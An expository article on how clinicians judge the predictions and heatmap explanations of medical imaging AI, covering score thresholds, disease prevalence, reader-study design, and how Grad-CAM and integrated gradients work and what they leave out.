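# Clinicians' calibration to the predictions and visual explanations of medical imaging AI

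## How image-reading models assist clinicians, and what calibration means

Medical imaging AI is software that takes an image of the body, such as an X-ray, CT scan, ultrasound frame or retinal photograph, and returns a prediction about it, such as that a lung has collapsed or that a mole is probably malignant. Most current programs are neural networks, which developers train on large collections of images with known diagnoses. When a hospital uses such a program as an aid, a clinician still makes the diagnosis and is responsible for it, and so must decide how much weight to give each prediction. Many programs also display a picture, usually a coloured heatmap, meant to show what the prediction is based on, and the clinician must decide how much weight to give that too. A clinician who gives the predictions and pictures the weight they deserve is calibrated, in a sense of the word that comes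 from older research on industrial automation.

### From image to decision

*CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* is a study of hChestXR, a program in routine hospital use. The program processes each chest X-ray automatically as it enters the hospital's image archive. Software of this kind typically resizes the image and standardises its pixel values, and a neural network then turns the pixels, layer by layer, into numbers. hChestXR produces eight numbers, each a confidence score from 1 to 100 for one finding, such as pneumothorax (air that has leaked into the space around a lung, which can make it collapse), fluid around the lung, or fracture. If a score is above 50, the program counts the finding as positive and marks its location on the image. The manufacturer set this threshold, and the hospital did not change it.

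Suppose the program gives the man's X-ray a score of 71 for pneumothorax and marks the top of the left lung. The physician, who has also looked at the X-ray and examined the man, can accept the finding and treat it, reject it, or order a CT scan to confirm it or rule it out. At a score of 49, the program would have reported only a negative result, as it would for a score of 3, because physicians could not access scores of 50 or below.

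### What the model predicts, and what it shows in support

A prediction can take several forms. The simplest is a label, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". A score attaches a number to the label. Lunit INSIGHT CXR, another commercial chest X-ray program, gives each of ten findings a score from 0 to 100, according to *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*. A measurement is a quantity with a unit. For example, the model that Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025) estimates the age of a fetus, in weeks, from an ultrasound image of its head. A box is a rectangle around a suspected abnormality. An outline, or segmentation, traces the border of an organ or lesion pixel by pixel.

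Visual explanations accompany the prediction and are there to help a person understand how the model arrived at it. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for practising radiologists, covers the main kinds:

- A heatmap, or saliency map, is a coloured overlay marking the image regions that some method scores as influential for the prediction, often by tracing gradients back through the network.
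- Similar cases are earlier images that the software retrieves for comparison with the new one.
- Prototypes are typical images, or parts of images, that the model learned in training and compares with each new image, so that the explanation takes the form "this looks like that".
- A counterfactual image shows what the patient's image would have to look like for the model to predict something else.
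- Concept explanations relate the prediction to features that radiologists already have names for, such as the spiky edge of a lung nodule.

Heatmaps were the most frequently examined kind of explanation in the 51 studies that *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviewed. It seems better to treat a confidence rating as part of the prediction, because it estimates how likely the output is to be correct but doesn't explain how the model produced it. *Evaluating Explainability* (2026), however, includes confidence ratings among explanations.

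A box on an image can be either the AI's prediction or an explanation of that prediction. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes on them. The experimenters told them that the boxes were AI outputs with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, but had in fact drawn the boxes by hand to meet those figures. A box of this kind is a prediction that something abnormal lies inside it. The radiologist checks it by looking inside for a lesion, then searches the rest of the lungs, because a detector with 80% sensitivity misses about one abnormality in five.

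*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for diabetic eye disease whose boxes show the evidence for a prediction about the whole image. The model divides a retinal photograph into small overlapping patches, scores each for evidence of disease, and averages the scores into a single prediction. The clinician then sees up to twelve boxes around the patches with the most evidence. When the researchers compared regions like these with lesions that ophthalmologists had marked, 96% of the regions contained a lesion. They did not measure how many lesions had no box, because the model's task was to classify the image and a diagnosis can be supported without finding every lesion. A clinician who took an unboxed area of retina to be healthy would therefore be relying on an untested assumption. The useful checks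 are whether the boxed patches drove the prediction, which this model's construction ensures, and whether their contents support it. If the boxes contain no lesions, the clinician has a reason to doubt the diagnosis of the whole eye, whereas an empty box from a detector is a false alarm only at that spot.

Heatmaps have the same two uses. Lunit's program displays one to show where a finding is, so the map is both part of the prediction and an explanation of it.

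### Calibration of a model

In statistics, a model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Among all the images to which it gives a probability *p* of disease, a share *p* should have the disease:

P(disease | stated probability = *p*) = *p*, for every value of *p*.

If a model gives each of 200 chest X-rays an 80% probability of pneumothorax, and CT scans confirm a pneumothorax in 160 of the patients, the model is calibrated at that probability. If the scans confirm only 110, the true frequency is 55% and the model is overconfident.

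The calibrated model does not show which 40 of the 200 patients are the exceptions. A model can also be calibrated without being useful. If one X-ray in ten shows a pneumothorax, a program that gave every patient a probability of 10% would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell sick patients from healthy ones.

A number on a screen is not necessarily a probability. The man's 71 is a confidence score, and the investigators who studied hChestXR could not analyse its calibration because they had no access to the lower scores. According to the radiologists' review, a score indicates how strongly a model favours a prediction, while the reliability of that prediction needs a separate estimate. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) gave lay people judging photographs of skin lesions a melanoma score out of 100, a heatmap, and a reliability score for how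 closely the image resembled the model's training data. One lesion scored 98 for melanoma and 11 for reliability.

### Calibration of a person

A person can also be calibrated, meaning that their trust in a system matches what the system can do. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) traces this idea to human-factors research (the study of how people work with machines) in the 1980s. The standard treatment is Lee and See's review, *Trust in automation* (2004). They define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust that exceeds the machine's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. In one of their examples of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for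 24 hours until it ran aground. In an example of distrust, paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

Two further terms from Lee and See matter a good deal for image reading. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function of the system, or to a particular moment, instead of to the whole system. A program might be right on 95% of X-rays with a suspected large effusion and 65% of those with a suspected small nodule. If a radiologist sees equal numbers of both and expects the program to be right 80% of the time on either, the radiologist's trust matches the program's accuracy on average. But it is too low for every effusion and too high for every nodule, so it doesn't help the radiologist choose which predictions to double-check. The program that gave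 everyone 10% had much the same fault.

Reliance is what a person does with a model's output, as distinct from trust, which is an attitude. Over-reliance is following the model when it is wrong, and under-reliance is overriding or ignoring it when it is right. Lee and See use the older terms misuse and disuse. A measurement may not be clearly right or wrong, so Nicolson and colleagues compare the model's error with the clinician's own. In their scheme, a sonographer over-relies by moving towards a model estimate that is worse than the sonographer's first estimate, and under-relies by not moving towards a better one.

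Clinicians' reliance on a program depends on their trust in it, but also on their workload and self-confidence. A radiologist who has a sound idea of when a program fails may still accept a bad prediction at the end of a long shift. Researchers often blur the difference between trust and reliance. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that studies measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow the AI. Such counts are evidence about a clinician's calibration, but calibration itself concerns what the clinician expects of the program.

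### Two kinds of calibration, and a claim about them

When a program shows both a prediction and a visual explanation, a clinician can be calibrated to each. Clinicians are calibrated to the predictions if they accurately judge how often the model is right and in which cases. They are calibrated to the explanations if they know what a visual explanation does and does not show, and how its appearance relates to whether the model is right.

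A clinician can be well calibrated to a program's predictions but not to its visual explanations, or the reverse. A radiologist may have learned over several years that a program mistakes skin folds for pneumothorax, and still believe that a heatmap highlighting the top of the lung confirms the finding. A colleague who has read the technical literature on heatmaps may be rightly skeptical of the map but not know how often the program is right.

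Assistance may be useful even when both kinds are not present. In the fetal-age study, the clinicians' unaided estimates were off by 23.5 days on average and the model's by 9.4, so a clinician who copied the model every time would have cut the error by more than half while knowing nothing about when it fails. The radiologists' review comes close to saying that both kinds are required when it describes calibrated trust as necessary for safe collaboration and explanations as the means to it. As a general claim, this is a hypothesis, and whether it holds probably depends on whether "useful" means better average accuracy, fewer uncaught model errors, or time saved.

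### How reader studies test assistance

Most of the evidence comes from reader studies, experiments in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of images, usually with and without assistance. The researchers score the answers against a reference standard, the diagnosis or measurement they treat as the truth. For a chest X-ray, this may come from a CT scan of the same patient. *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening* used whether the patient had cancer within two years of the scan. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argued in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that the best way to show that a system works is to test it on the real task, with doctors making diagnoses.

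The most complete study design has three conditions. In the study by Djoumessi and colleagues, six ophthalmologists graded 60 retinal photographs unaided, 60 with the model's prediction and its confidence, and 60 with explanatory boxes added. Comparing the first two conditions shows the effect of the prediction, and comparing the last two shows the effect of the explanation. Many studies leave a condition out. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* compared unaided reading with reading alongside a heatmap, which measures the combined effect of the prediction and explanation. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 clinical participants received AI advice in four conditions: alone, with a heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both. That design isolates the effect of the explanations but doesn't compare them with unaided reading.

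The order of the readings also matters. In the pneumothorax study, physicians recorded a first opinion on each X-ray and revised it immediately with the heatmap in view, so the researchers could see each change of mind. Other studies separate the readings by a "washout" period so that readers forget the images. In *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Detecting Chest Pathologies*, the three readers worked unaided first and with AI a month later, so some of any improvement could have come from practice. The lung-cancer study avoided this with a crossover, in which each reader took half the cases with AI and half without, then swapped the halves after a month. Nicolson and colleagues ran their three stages in a fixed order, at least a day apart. Average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the predictions and to 14.3 with the explanations, but the second drop was not statistically significant.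 The study had only ten participants, so it could have missed a modest real benefit, and practice could have produced the small gain that did appear.

Researchers can observe over-reliance only on cases that the model gets wrong, and an accurate model gets few wrong, so they tend to choose the cases deliberately. Djoumessi and colleagues picked each set of 60 photographs so that the model was wrong on 15, which made its accuracy 75%, compared with 90.6% on the full test set. An ophthalmologist who expected the model to be right nine times in ten would have overtrusted it on these photographs.

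## What a clinician has to know about the model's task and predictions

An accuracy figure such as that 90.6% describes how often a model correctly answered one question, for one group of patients, judged against one standard. A clinician has to know the question, the patients and the standard to judge how likely the model is to be right about the next image. It also helps to know where the model tends to make errors, what information about the patient it lacked, and how often the clinician would be right without the model.

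### What pathologists asked about a prostate cancer assistant

Clinicians ask for much of this information themselves. In *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions for prostate cancer. Beyond the reasons for individual predictions, the pathologists wanted general facts about the model at the outset: its known strengths and limitations, its medical "point of view", and what its developers had optimised it for. They compared this to asking a colleague for a second opinion, where it helps to know the colleague's standards and how well they match one's own.

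*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by the same group, reports more specific requests. Pathologists wanted to know how the model performs on cases that people find difficult, whether it has access to the patient's history, who had labelled the training images, and whether it tends to grade cancers too severely or too leniently. They also asked whether the developers had favoured sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the model flags) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears).

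These interviews can't settle which facts matter, because the information people ask for doesn't always improve their judgement. A better argument that a fact matters is that a clinician is liable to make a particular mistake without it.

### The label and the reference standard

A model predicts the label its developers trained it on, which may be narrower than the clinician's question. CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, published a recollection of early complaints about computer-assisted screening of cell samples. The software caught squamous lesions, which arise in flat surface cells, but its developers had not trained it to catch a rare endometrial cancer, which starts in the lining of the womb. Anyone who read a negative result as "no cancer" could have missed that cancer. Similarly, hChestXR, the chest X-ray program, covers only eight findings, so an X-ray that is negative for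 all eight may still be abnormal.

Someone also had to decide the right answer for each image. In prostate cancer this is a matter of expert opinion, because pathologists grade the tumour by the pattern of its glands and often disagree. In the follow-up study, the researchers told 20 pathologists that the assistant's reference standard came from specialists in urological pathology, then had them grade biopsies with and without its help. One participant said that without this background they might have been more inclined to ignore the model and keep their first impression.

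Using information about who labelled the data in this way seems reasonable. If general pathologists had supplied the labels, disagreeing with the model would be like disagreeing with a colleague, and a high accuracy score would partly reflect how well the model reproduced that colleague's mistakes. A pathologist has more reason to look again after disagreeing with a model that closely matches specialists.

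### The score and the threshold

Developers set the threshold for a "positive" according to what they want the model for. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Prostate Cancer Diagnosis for Reduced Use of Immunohistochemistry* (2025) concerns a model that helps pathologists decide when an ambiguous biopsy needs an additional antibody stain. One rule the researchers tested was to order the stain whenever the predicted probability of cancer exceeded 1%. This makes sense if the aim is to miss almost no cancers, but a slide with a 2% probability then counts as positive. A pathologist who took "positive" to mean "probably cancer" would suspect cancer more strongly than the model's output justifies.

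Negative results are the informative ones under such a rule because they would let the pathologist skip the stain. At higher thresholds, the model missed some slides that the reference standard counted as cancer. When pathologists re-examined these slides, the vast majority contained only tiny areas of low-grade change, which warranted a diagnosis of "atypical" or "suspicious", not definite cancer. The number of cancers that a given threshold appears to miss therefore depends partly on the reference standard.

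The wording on a screen can make it hard to tell what a model predicted. *DR-LabStack* (Xu, Liu and Liang, 2026) puts four models for diabetic eye disease behind a single web form. The software applies a cut-off of 0.5 to each model's output, then displays either "High Risk of DR!" or "Low Risk of DR!". Two of the models return a regression score, and the other two return a yes-or-no classification. Xu and colleagues point out that using the same cut-off does not put the four outputs on a common probability scale. A physician therefore cannot assume that "High Risk" means "more likely than not". These models use laboratory results and other patient data instead of images, but an imaging program could have the same problem.

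### The patients and scanners in the tests

Models often perform worse on images from outside the collection they were trained on. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a model on photographs from UK Biobank, a large research collection. According to the review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, its accuracy was 86.5% on that collection and 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere. Gu and Haeri (2024) describe similar variation in pathology, where developers have often trained models on limited data.

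A model can learn features of a hospital or its equipment along with features of the disease. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many models for chest X-rays learned to use the letters that mark the left and right side of the image, according to slides published by the National Academies. This shortcut works only as long as the markers correlate with the diagnosis. If a hospital uses different markers or replaces its scanner, the published accuracy may no longer apply, and a radiologist who knows only that figure has no reason to suspect this.

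The patients in a study can also differ from those a clinician sees. Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports a comparison of three AI systems with 652 physicians on 1,117 cases of skin lesions. The patients were largely of European ancestry, and few had darker skin. A dermatologist who applies the results to a patient with dark skin is extrapolating, and may not realise it.

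### How common the disease is

Even if a model's sensitivity and specificity are the same in a new clinic, the meaning of a positive result can change completely. The share of flags that are right depends on prevalence, the proportion of patients who have the disease:

P(disease | flag) = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Take a pneumothorax program with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and run it on 1,000 patients at three levels of prevalence.

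| Prevalence | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right | Negatives that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 98.8% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8.3% | 99.9% |

The program's overall accuracy is 90% in every row, so a clinician who knows the accuracy can still make this mistake. At 1% prevalence, the tenth of healthy patients whom the program wrongly flags far outnumber the sick.

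Researchers and trainers often include extra cases of disease in a set of images, because a realistic set would contain too few to learn much from. If a radiologist practises on a set in which half the patients have a pneumothorax, nine in ten of the program's flags will be right. If the radiologist then uses the same program on routine X-rays, where 1% of patients have one, eleven flags in twelve will be false. A radiologist who still expects nine in ten to be right will order many unnecessary CT scans or conclude that the program is broken.

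Clinicians can also learn to trust a model too little. After a year of false flags on routine X-rays, a radiologist may get used to dismissing them and keep doing so in an emergency department, where the patients have sudden chest pain and far more of the flags are correct. Clinicians don't need to work through the formula at the bedside, but they do need a rough idea of how common the disease is among patients like the current one, and of how common it was in the cases from which they learned what to expect of the model.

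### Which cases the model gets wrong

In the skin study, the best AI system was an image-only version of PanDerm. It correctly classified 94% of benign lesions, and its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.82. Its sensitivity was therefore about 70%, meaning it missed roughly three in ten malignant lesions. These included acral melanomas, which grow on the palms, on the soles and under the nails, apparently because its training images contained few of them. A dermatologist who knows only the 94% figure might accept a prediction of "benign" for a dark patch on the sole of a foot, where that prediction is especially unreliable.

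Developers can't always supply this sort of information. The pathologists who tried the prostate assistant wanted to know how well it performed on particular kinds of tissue, such as biopsies with some crushing. Cai and colleagues couldn't answer at first because they had collected labels for cancer grade but not for these subtypes. They added such labels later, mainly to improve the model.

Some of the assistant's errors were ones no pathologist would make. For example, it might divide a single gland down the middle and mark one half as cancer and the other as healthy. The likely misjudgement is under-reliance, because a pathologist who sees such an error without warning may start ignoring a program that is right about most slides. The researchers therefore explained that the model associates visual patterns with labels and has no training in biology, and gave examples of the strange results.

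### What information the model did not have

A hazy patch on a chest X-ray may suggest pneumonia in a patient with a fever and fluid from heart failure in a patient with swollen ankles. A program that receives only the image will give both patients the same score. The physician has to consider the fever or swelling alongside the score, and will not do so if they assume that the score already accounts for the patient's other clinical information.

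For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians in intensive and emergency care about predictive models, though not imaging models. The clinicians wanted to know when a model had not used some part of a patient's history, and they would accept a less accurate model if it was clear why it fell short. Developers may not provide this information unless the question is specific. When Cai and colleagues asked an engineer on another project to describe a model's inputs, the engineer answered "images and metadata". The researchers got a much more useful answer by asking which inputs a doctor would normally consider that the model did not receive, and which inputs the model received that the doctor could not see.

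A clinician who doesn't know what information a model has used can count the same evidence twice. If a skin model has already used the patient's age and risk factors, a dermatologist who raises its estimate because the patient is old and fair-skinned is counting those factors again. More information also doesn't necessarily make a model better. PanDerm's accuracy across nine diagnoses fell from 72.2% to 66.3% when the researchers gave it clinical photographs and patient data as well. They thought this was partly because the photographs were more complex than those it had trained on.

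### How accurate the clinician is on the same cases

Whether to follow a model depends on the alternative, which is usually the clinician's own reading. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model is right with probability *a*, and the clinician is right with probability *c*. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent,

P(model right | disagreement) = *a*(1 − *c*) / [*a*(1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *a*)]

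When a clinician and a model disagree on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, a model that is right 90% of the time will be right in 69% of the disagreements if the clinician is right 80% of the time, but in only 32% if the clinician is right 95% of the time. The first clinician should therefore usually defer to the model, and the second usually should not. In practice, errors are rarely independent, because some images, such as blurred ones, are hard for both the clinician and the model. This changes the percentages, but whichever of the two is more accurate on a set of cases will still be right more often when they disagree on those cases.

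In the skin study, dermatologists with more than ten years' experience chose the right one of nine diagnoses in 74.2% of cases, compared with 72.2% for PanDerm and 59.1% for readers with less than a year's experience. In *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Significantly Improves Gleason Grading of Prostate Biopsies by Pathologists* (2020), most of the pathologists with over 15 years' experience had often outperformed the AI when working without it. With its help, their accuracy stayed about the same, but they reported grading faster.

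An overall comparison can mislead, however, because whether the model or the clinician does better may depend on the question. A clinician therefore needs a comparison for the specific decision being made. In the skin study, when the only question was whether a lesion was benign or malignant, PanDerm's balanced accuracy was 0.82 and the physicians' was 0.65, but the physicians caught more of the malignant lesions.

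Cai and colleagues gave pathologists standard performance figures for the prostate assistant, but the pathologists did not know what to do with them, partly because they had no equivalent figures for themselves. The team then compared the model with general pathologists grade by grade and found it particularly good at telling the mildest grade group from the next one up, where pathologists tended to grade too high. They turned this into advice that pathologists who are unsure between the two groups should carefully consider the assistant's suggestion if it is the milder one.

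After the study, nine of the 17 pathologists who gave feedback mentioned this advice. With the assistant, those nine graded 78% of cases correctly, compared with 72% for the others. Without it, the two groups scored 71% and 69%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers made this comparison after the fact, and the pathologists who remembered the advice may have paid more attention to the assistant. But the similar unaided scores make it less likely that the nine were just better pathologists.

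### Comparing a prediction with one's own judgement

Left to themselves, clinicians seem to judge a prediction largely by whether they agree with it. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed a team of developers and three hospital clinicians in Norway for 18 months. The team's model uses a three-minute video to estimate an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder caused by early brain damage. The clinicians tried it on nine infants and saw each prediction only after deciding on the infant's care.

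The developers first asked the clinicians what explanations they would need, but got no useful answer. They then showed the clinicians only the model's risk estimate and waited for questions. The model gave the first infant a risk of 1%, and the clinicians agreed and were not very interested. It also gave the second infant 1%, but the clinicians had noticed some slightly worrying signs. One of them, Hanne, asked to see what the model had detected in the video, to find out "if we are thinking alike".

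The developers responded with a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second stretch of video. For the third infant, whose overall predicted risk was 8%, the graph rose at the end. The clinicians replayed the last 30 seconds and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence if there are no other signs. They now had a plausible reason for the 8% prediction and could disregard the prediction.

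For the eighth infant, the model gave a risk of 76%, far above its cut-off of 35%, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. Hanne's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did a formal assessment of the infant's movements, on which the infant did poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to watch the infant more closely.

Sporsem and colleagues conclude that clinicians came to trust the model because they could check its output against their own assessment. This is good evidence of what at least three clinicians want, but weaker evidence that their trust was well placed. Clinicians usually can't diagnose cerebral palsy with confidence until a child is between one and two years old, so nobody knew at the time which assessment of the eighth infant was right. Clinicians who accept the predictions they agree with and investigate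 only the rest will never re-examine a case that both they and the model got wrong.

The comparison also leaves out facts that no single video can show. About nine in ten infants in the screening programme do not have cerebral palsy, so if the model had the 90% sensitivity and specificity of the earlier example, half of its alarms would be false.

### Tasks that clinicians cannot do unaided

Hanne could compare the model's judgement with her own, but ophthalmologists can't do that when a model predicts a patient's sex from a photograph of a healthy retina, because they can't tell male retinas from female ones. A model trained on about 1.8 million images did this with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.97, which means that, given one photograph of each sex, it scores the male one as more likely to be male 97% of the time. Clinicians don't need AI to find out a patient's sex, but the task is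 useful to researchers because they know the right answer for every image and the experts can't see it. The model has therefore learned to detect something new rather than to copy a skill that doctors already have.

Can clinicians learn such a task from the model? In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues trained a smaller model to predict sex. They studied its heatmaps, along with images they had altered to shift the model's prediction towards male or female, and drew up 14 hypotheses about how male and female eyes differ. Nine held up on 100 new photographs, and five of those held up again on another 400. In male eyes, the area around the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) was darker, and the network of blood vessels was longer and more branched.

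The researchers then spent about 15 minutes teaching these differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images. Participants had to pick the male photograph from a pair. The ophthalmologists improved from 51.6% correct, which is no better than chance, to 65.9%. The other group improved from 52.0% to 66.2%, so the ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage.

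This is a real gain, but it came from measurements and statistical tests, and most of the initial hypotheses failed. The heatmaps showed only that the model drew on the optic disc and the vessels, not what about them differed between the sexes.

The new skill would also be of little use for checking a good model. The AUC measures how often a model picks the male photograph from a pair, so it can be compared with the ophthalmologists' accuracy at the same task. The trained ophthalmologists scored 66%, the model they learned from scored 66% and 73% on two test sets, and the best model scored 97%. By the formula for disagreements, again assuming independent errors, the best model would be right in about 97% of its disagreements with an untrained ophthalmologist and 94% of those with a trained one, so either would nearly always be wrong to override it.

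For a task like this, clinicians have to rely on other people's tests of the model to know what to expect from it. Korot and colleagues found that their model was correct for 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with disease of the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina that provides the sharpest vision. An ophthalmologist who knows this result can expect less of the model when they see a diseased fovea, even though they cannot tell whether a particular answer is wrong.

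## What a clinician has to know about a visual explanation

The heatmaps in the study of male and female retinas showed which regions of the image the model's prediction relied on, but not which features in those regions mattered. Heatmaps of other images have the same limitation because it comes from how software computes them. A clinician who knows the main steps of that computation can work out which conclusions a heatmap supports.

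### How software makes a Grad-CAM heatmap

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, is probably the most popular method. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues designed it for convolutional neural networks (*Grad-CAM*, 2016), in which each layer produces a stack of feature maps. A feature map is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one visual pattern is present in each part of the image. The patterns become more complex from layer to layer. After the last convolutional layer, the network condenses the maps into one score for each possible answer.

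To make a heatmap, the software:

1. runs the image through the network and stores the feature maps from the last convolutional layer;
2. takes one possible answer, such as "pneumothorax", and calculates how much its score would change if the number in each cell of each feature map rose slightly (the gradient);
3. averages these gradients across each feature map, which gives that feature map a single weight;
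4. multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results together cell by cell, and sets any negative total to zero;
5. enlarges the grid to the size of the image and colours it, usually with red for the highest values.

In symbols, let *y* be the score, *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) the number in row *i* and column *j* of feature map *k*, and *Z* the number of cells. The weight of feature map *k* and the heatmap's value in each cell are

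*w*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

*L*(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ *w*ₖ *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*))

Suppose the model had only two feature maps, one that responds to thin bright lines and one that responds to lung markings, the fine shadows of blood vessels that are missing where air has replaced lung. For pneumothorax, the first might have a weight of 0.5 and the second −0.3. In a cell where their values are 4 and 1, the total is 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.7, and the heatmap is red. In a cell where their values are 1 and 3, the total is −0.4, which the software sets to zero.

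In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid was 14 by 14 cells. On a chest X-ray 42 cm wide, each cell would cover a square 3 cm across. Enlarging the grid smooths the borders between cells, so the heatmap looks more precise than it is.

### Integrated gradients and the choice of a baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a method called integrated gradients, which gives every pixel its own value. It compares the image *x* with a baseline image *x*′, usually a completely black one. The software fades the baseline into the image in small steps, and at each step calculates how much a slight change in each pixel would change the model's output *F*. The value for pixel *i* is

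(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ d*t*

The values can be positive or negative, and they add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline. If the model gives an X-ray a probability of 0.90 and a black baseline image 0.02, the values add up to 0.88. The values in a Grad-CAM heatmap don't add up this way, partly because the software discards the negative totals.

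The baseline matters because a pixel that is the same in the baseline and the image being explained gets a value of zero, however the model used it. Air looks dark on an X-ray, so with a black baseline, the dark space around a collapsed lung will get very little of the credit for a prediction of pneumothorax, and brighter structures nearby will get most of it. A clinician who thought the heatmap showed which areas the model had used would be misled, even though it was calculated correctly.

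### What a heatmap leaves out

A Grad-CAM heatmap shows which parts of the image raised the model's score for one answer. This can be useful, for example when the highlighted part lies outside the patient's body.

A heatmap does not show what the model detected in the highlighted area. Because the software adds all the feature maps together, the same red patch over the top of a lung could come from the edge of a collapsed lung, a fold of skin or a medical tube.

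The heatmap also omits evidence against the answer. In the example above, lung markings counted against pneumothorax, but the cell where they dominated was blank, just like a cell where the model found nothing relevant. Selvaraju and colleagues displayed such evidence by reversing the sign of the gradients, but this produces a second heatmap, and clinical software may show only the first.

A clear heatmap does not mean that the model is confident, either. Selvaraju and colleagues made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a dog and a cat until the network gave a probability of 0.9999 that it showed an airliner. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell to about one in 10²⁰, but the heatmap for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. The researchers presented this as a strength, because tampering with the image doesn't easily disrupt the method. For a clinician, it means that software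 can draw a convincing heatmap for a disease that the model has all but ruled out.

In *Calibrate to Interpret*, Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022) adjusted the calibration of models that classify ordinary photographs. Some kinds of heatmap changed considerably, but Grad-CAM heatmaps changed little in early experiments. This is expected for temperature scaling, one of the adjustments, which divides all the model's scores by the same number before converting them to probabilities. Every gradient shrinks by the same factor, so the pattern of the heatmap stays the same. Software that stretches each heatmap to fill the same range of colours will therefore produce an identical picture, even if the stated probability of disease has dropped from 95% to 70%.

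### Faithfulness, plausibility and localisation

People praise heatmaps for different qualities. A heatmap is faithful if it marks what the model's output depended on, and plausible if it looks reasonable to a clinician. It localises a lesion if it marks where the lesion is.

*Evaluating Explainability*, by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, gives an example of a heatmap that is faithful and useful but not plausible. A classifier tells sick patients from healthy ones by using patient information in the background of the image, and the heatmap is faithful because it highlights that information. No radiologist would find it plausible, since the highlighted area is far from the tumour, but it is very useful because it reveals that the prediction rests on the wrong evidence. A heatmap that covered the tumour would have looked much better but hidden the problem.

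Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has a full account of what drove the output. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 photographs one at a time and recorded how much the network's score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the Grad-CAM heatmaps was 0.254, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. This was higher than for the older methods they tested, but still not high. The test is also imperfect, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, because a partly covered photograph may be unlike anything the network saw in training, and its score may fall for that reason alone.

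Localisation is easier to measure. In *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning*, Van Craenendonck, Elen and colleagues (2020) combined three neural networks with ten heatmap methods and tested them with 54 retinal photographs on which specialists had outlined the signs of diabetic eye disease. They divided each photograph into a 10-by-10 grid and counted how many of the 15 cells with the most disease were also among the heatmap's 15 hottest. The average overlap ranged from 21% to 51% across combinations. All of them beat chance, but even the best, which used Grad-CAM, missed about half of the most diseased cells.

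It's unclear whether the low overlap means that the heatmaps were unfaithful. The networks may have relied on only some of the lesions, since one large haemorrhage could be enough for a diagnosis. Better localisation also didn't mean better diagnosis. With most heatmap methods, VGG16's maps matched the lesions best, but another network, InceptionV3, graded the disease slightly more accurately.

Van Craenendonck and colleagues tried Grad-CAM on every layer of each network and kept the layer whose heatmaps best matched the specialists' outlines. This is a sensible way to find lesions, but if the developer of a clinical program chooses the layer this way, a match between heatmap and lesion is weaker evidence of what the model relied on, because the match is partly a result of that choice.

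*Evaluating Explainability* measures plausibility by how much a heatmap overlaps with a marked lesion, which makes plausibility nearly the same as localisation. I would keep the two separate, because a clinician may reasonably expect a model to use the tissue around a lesion too.

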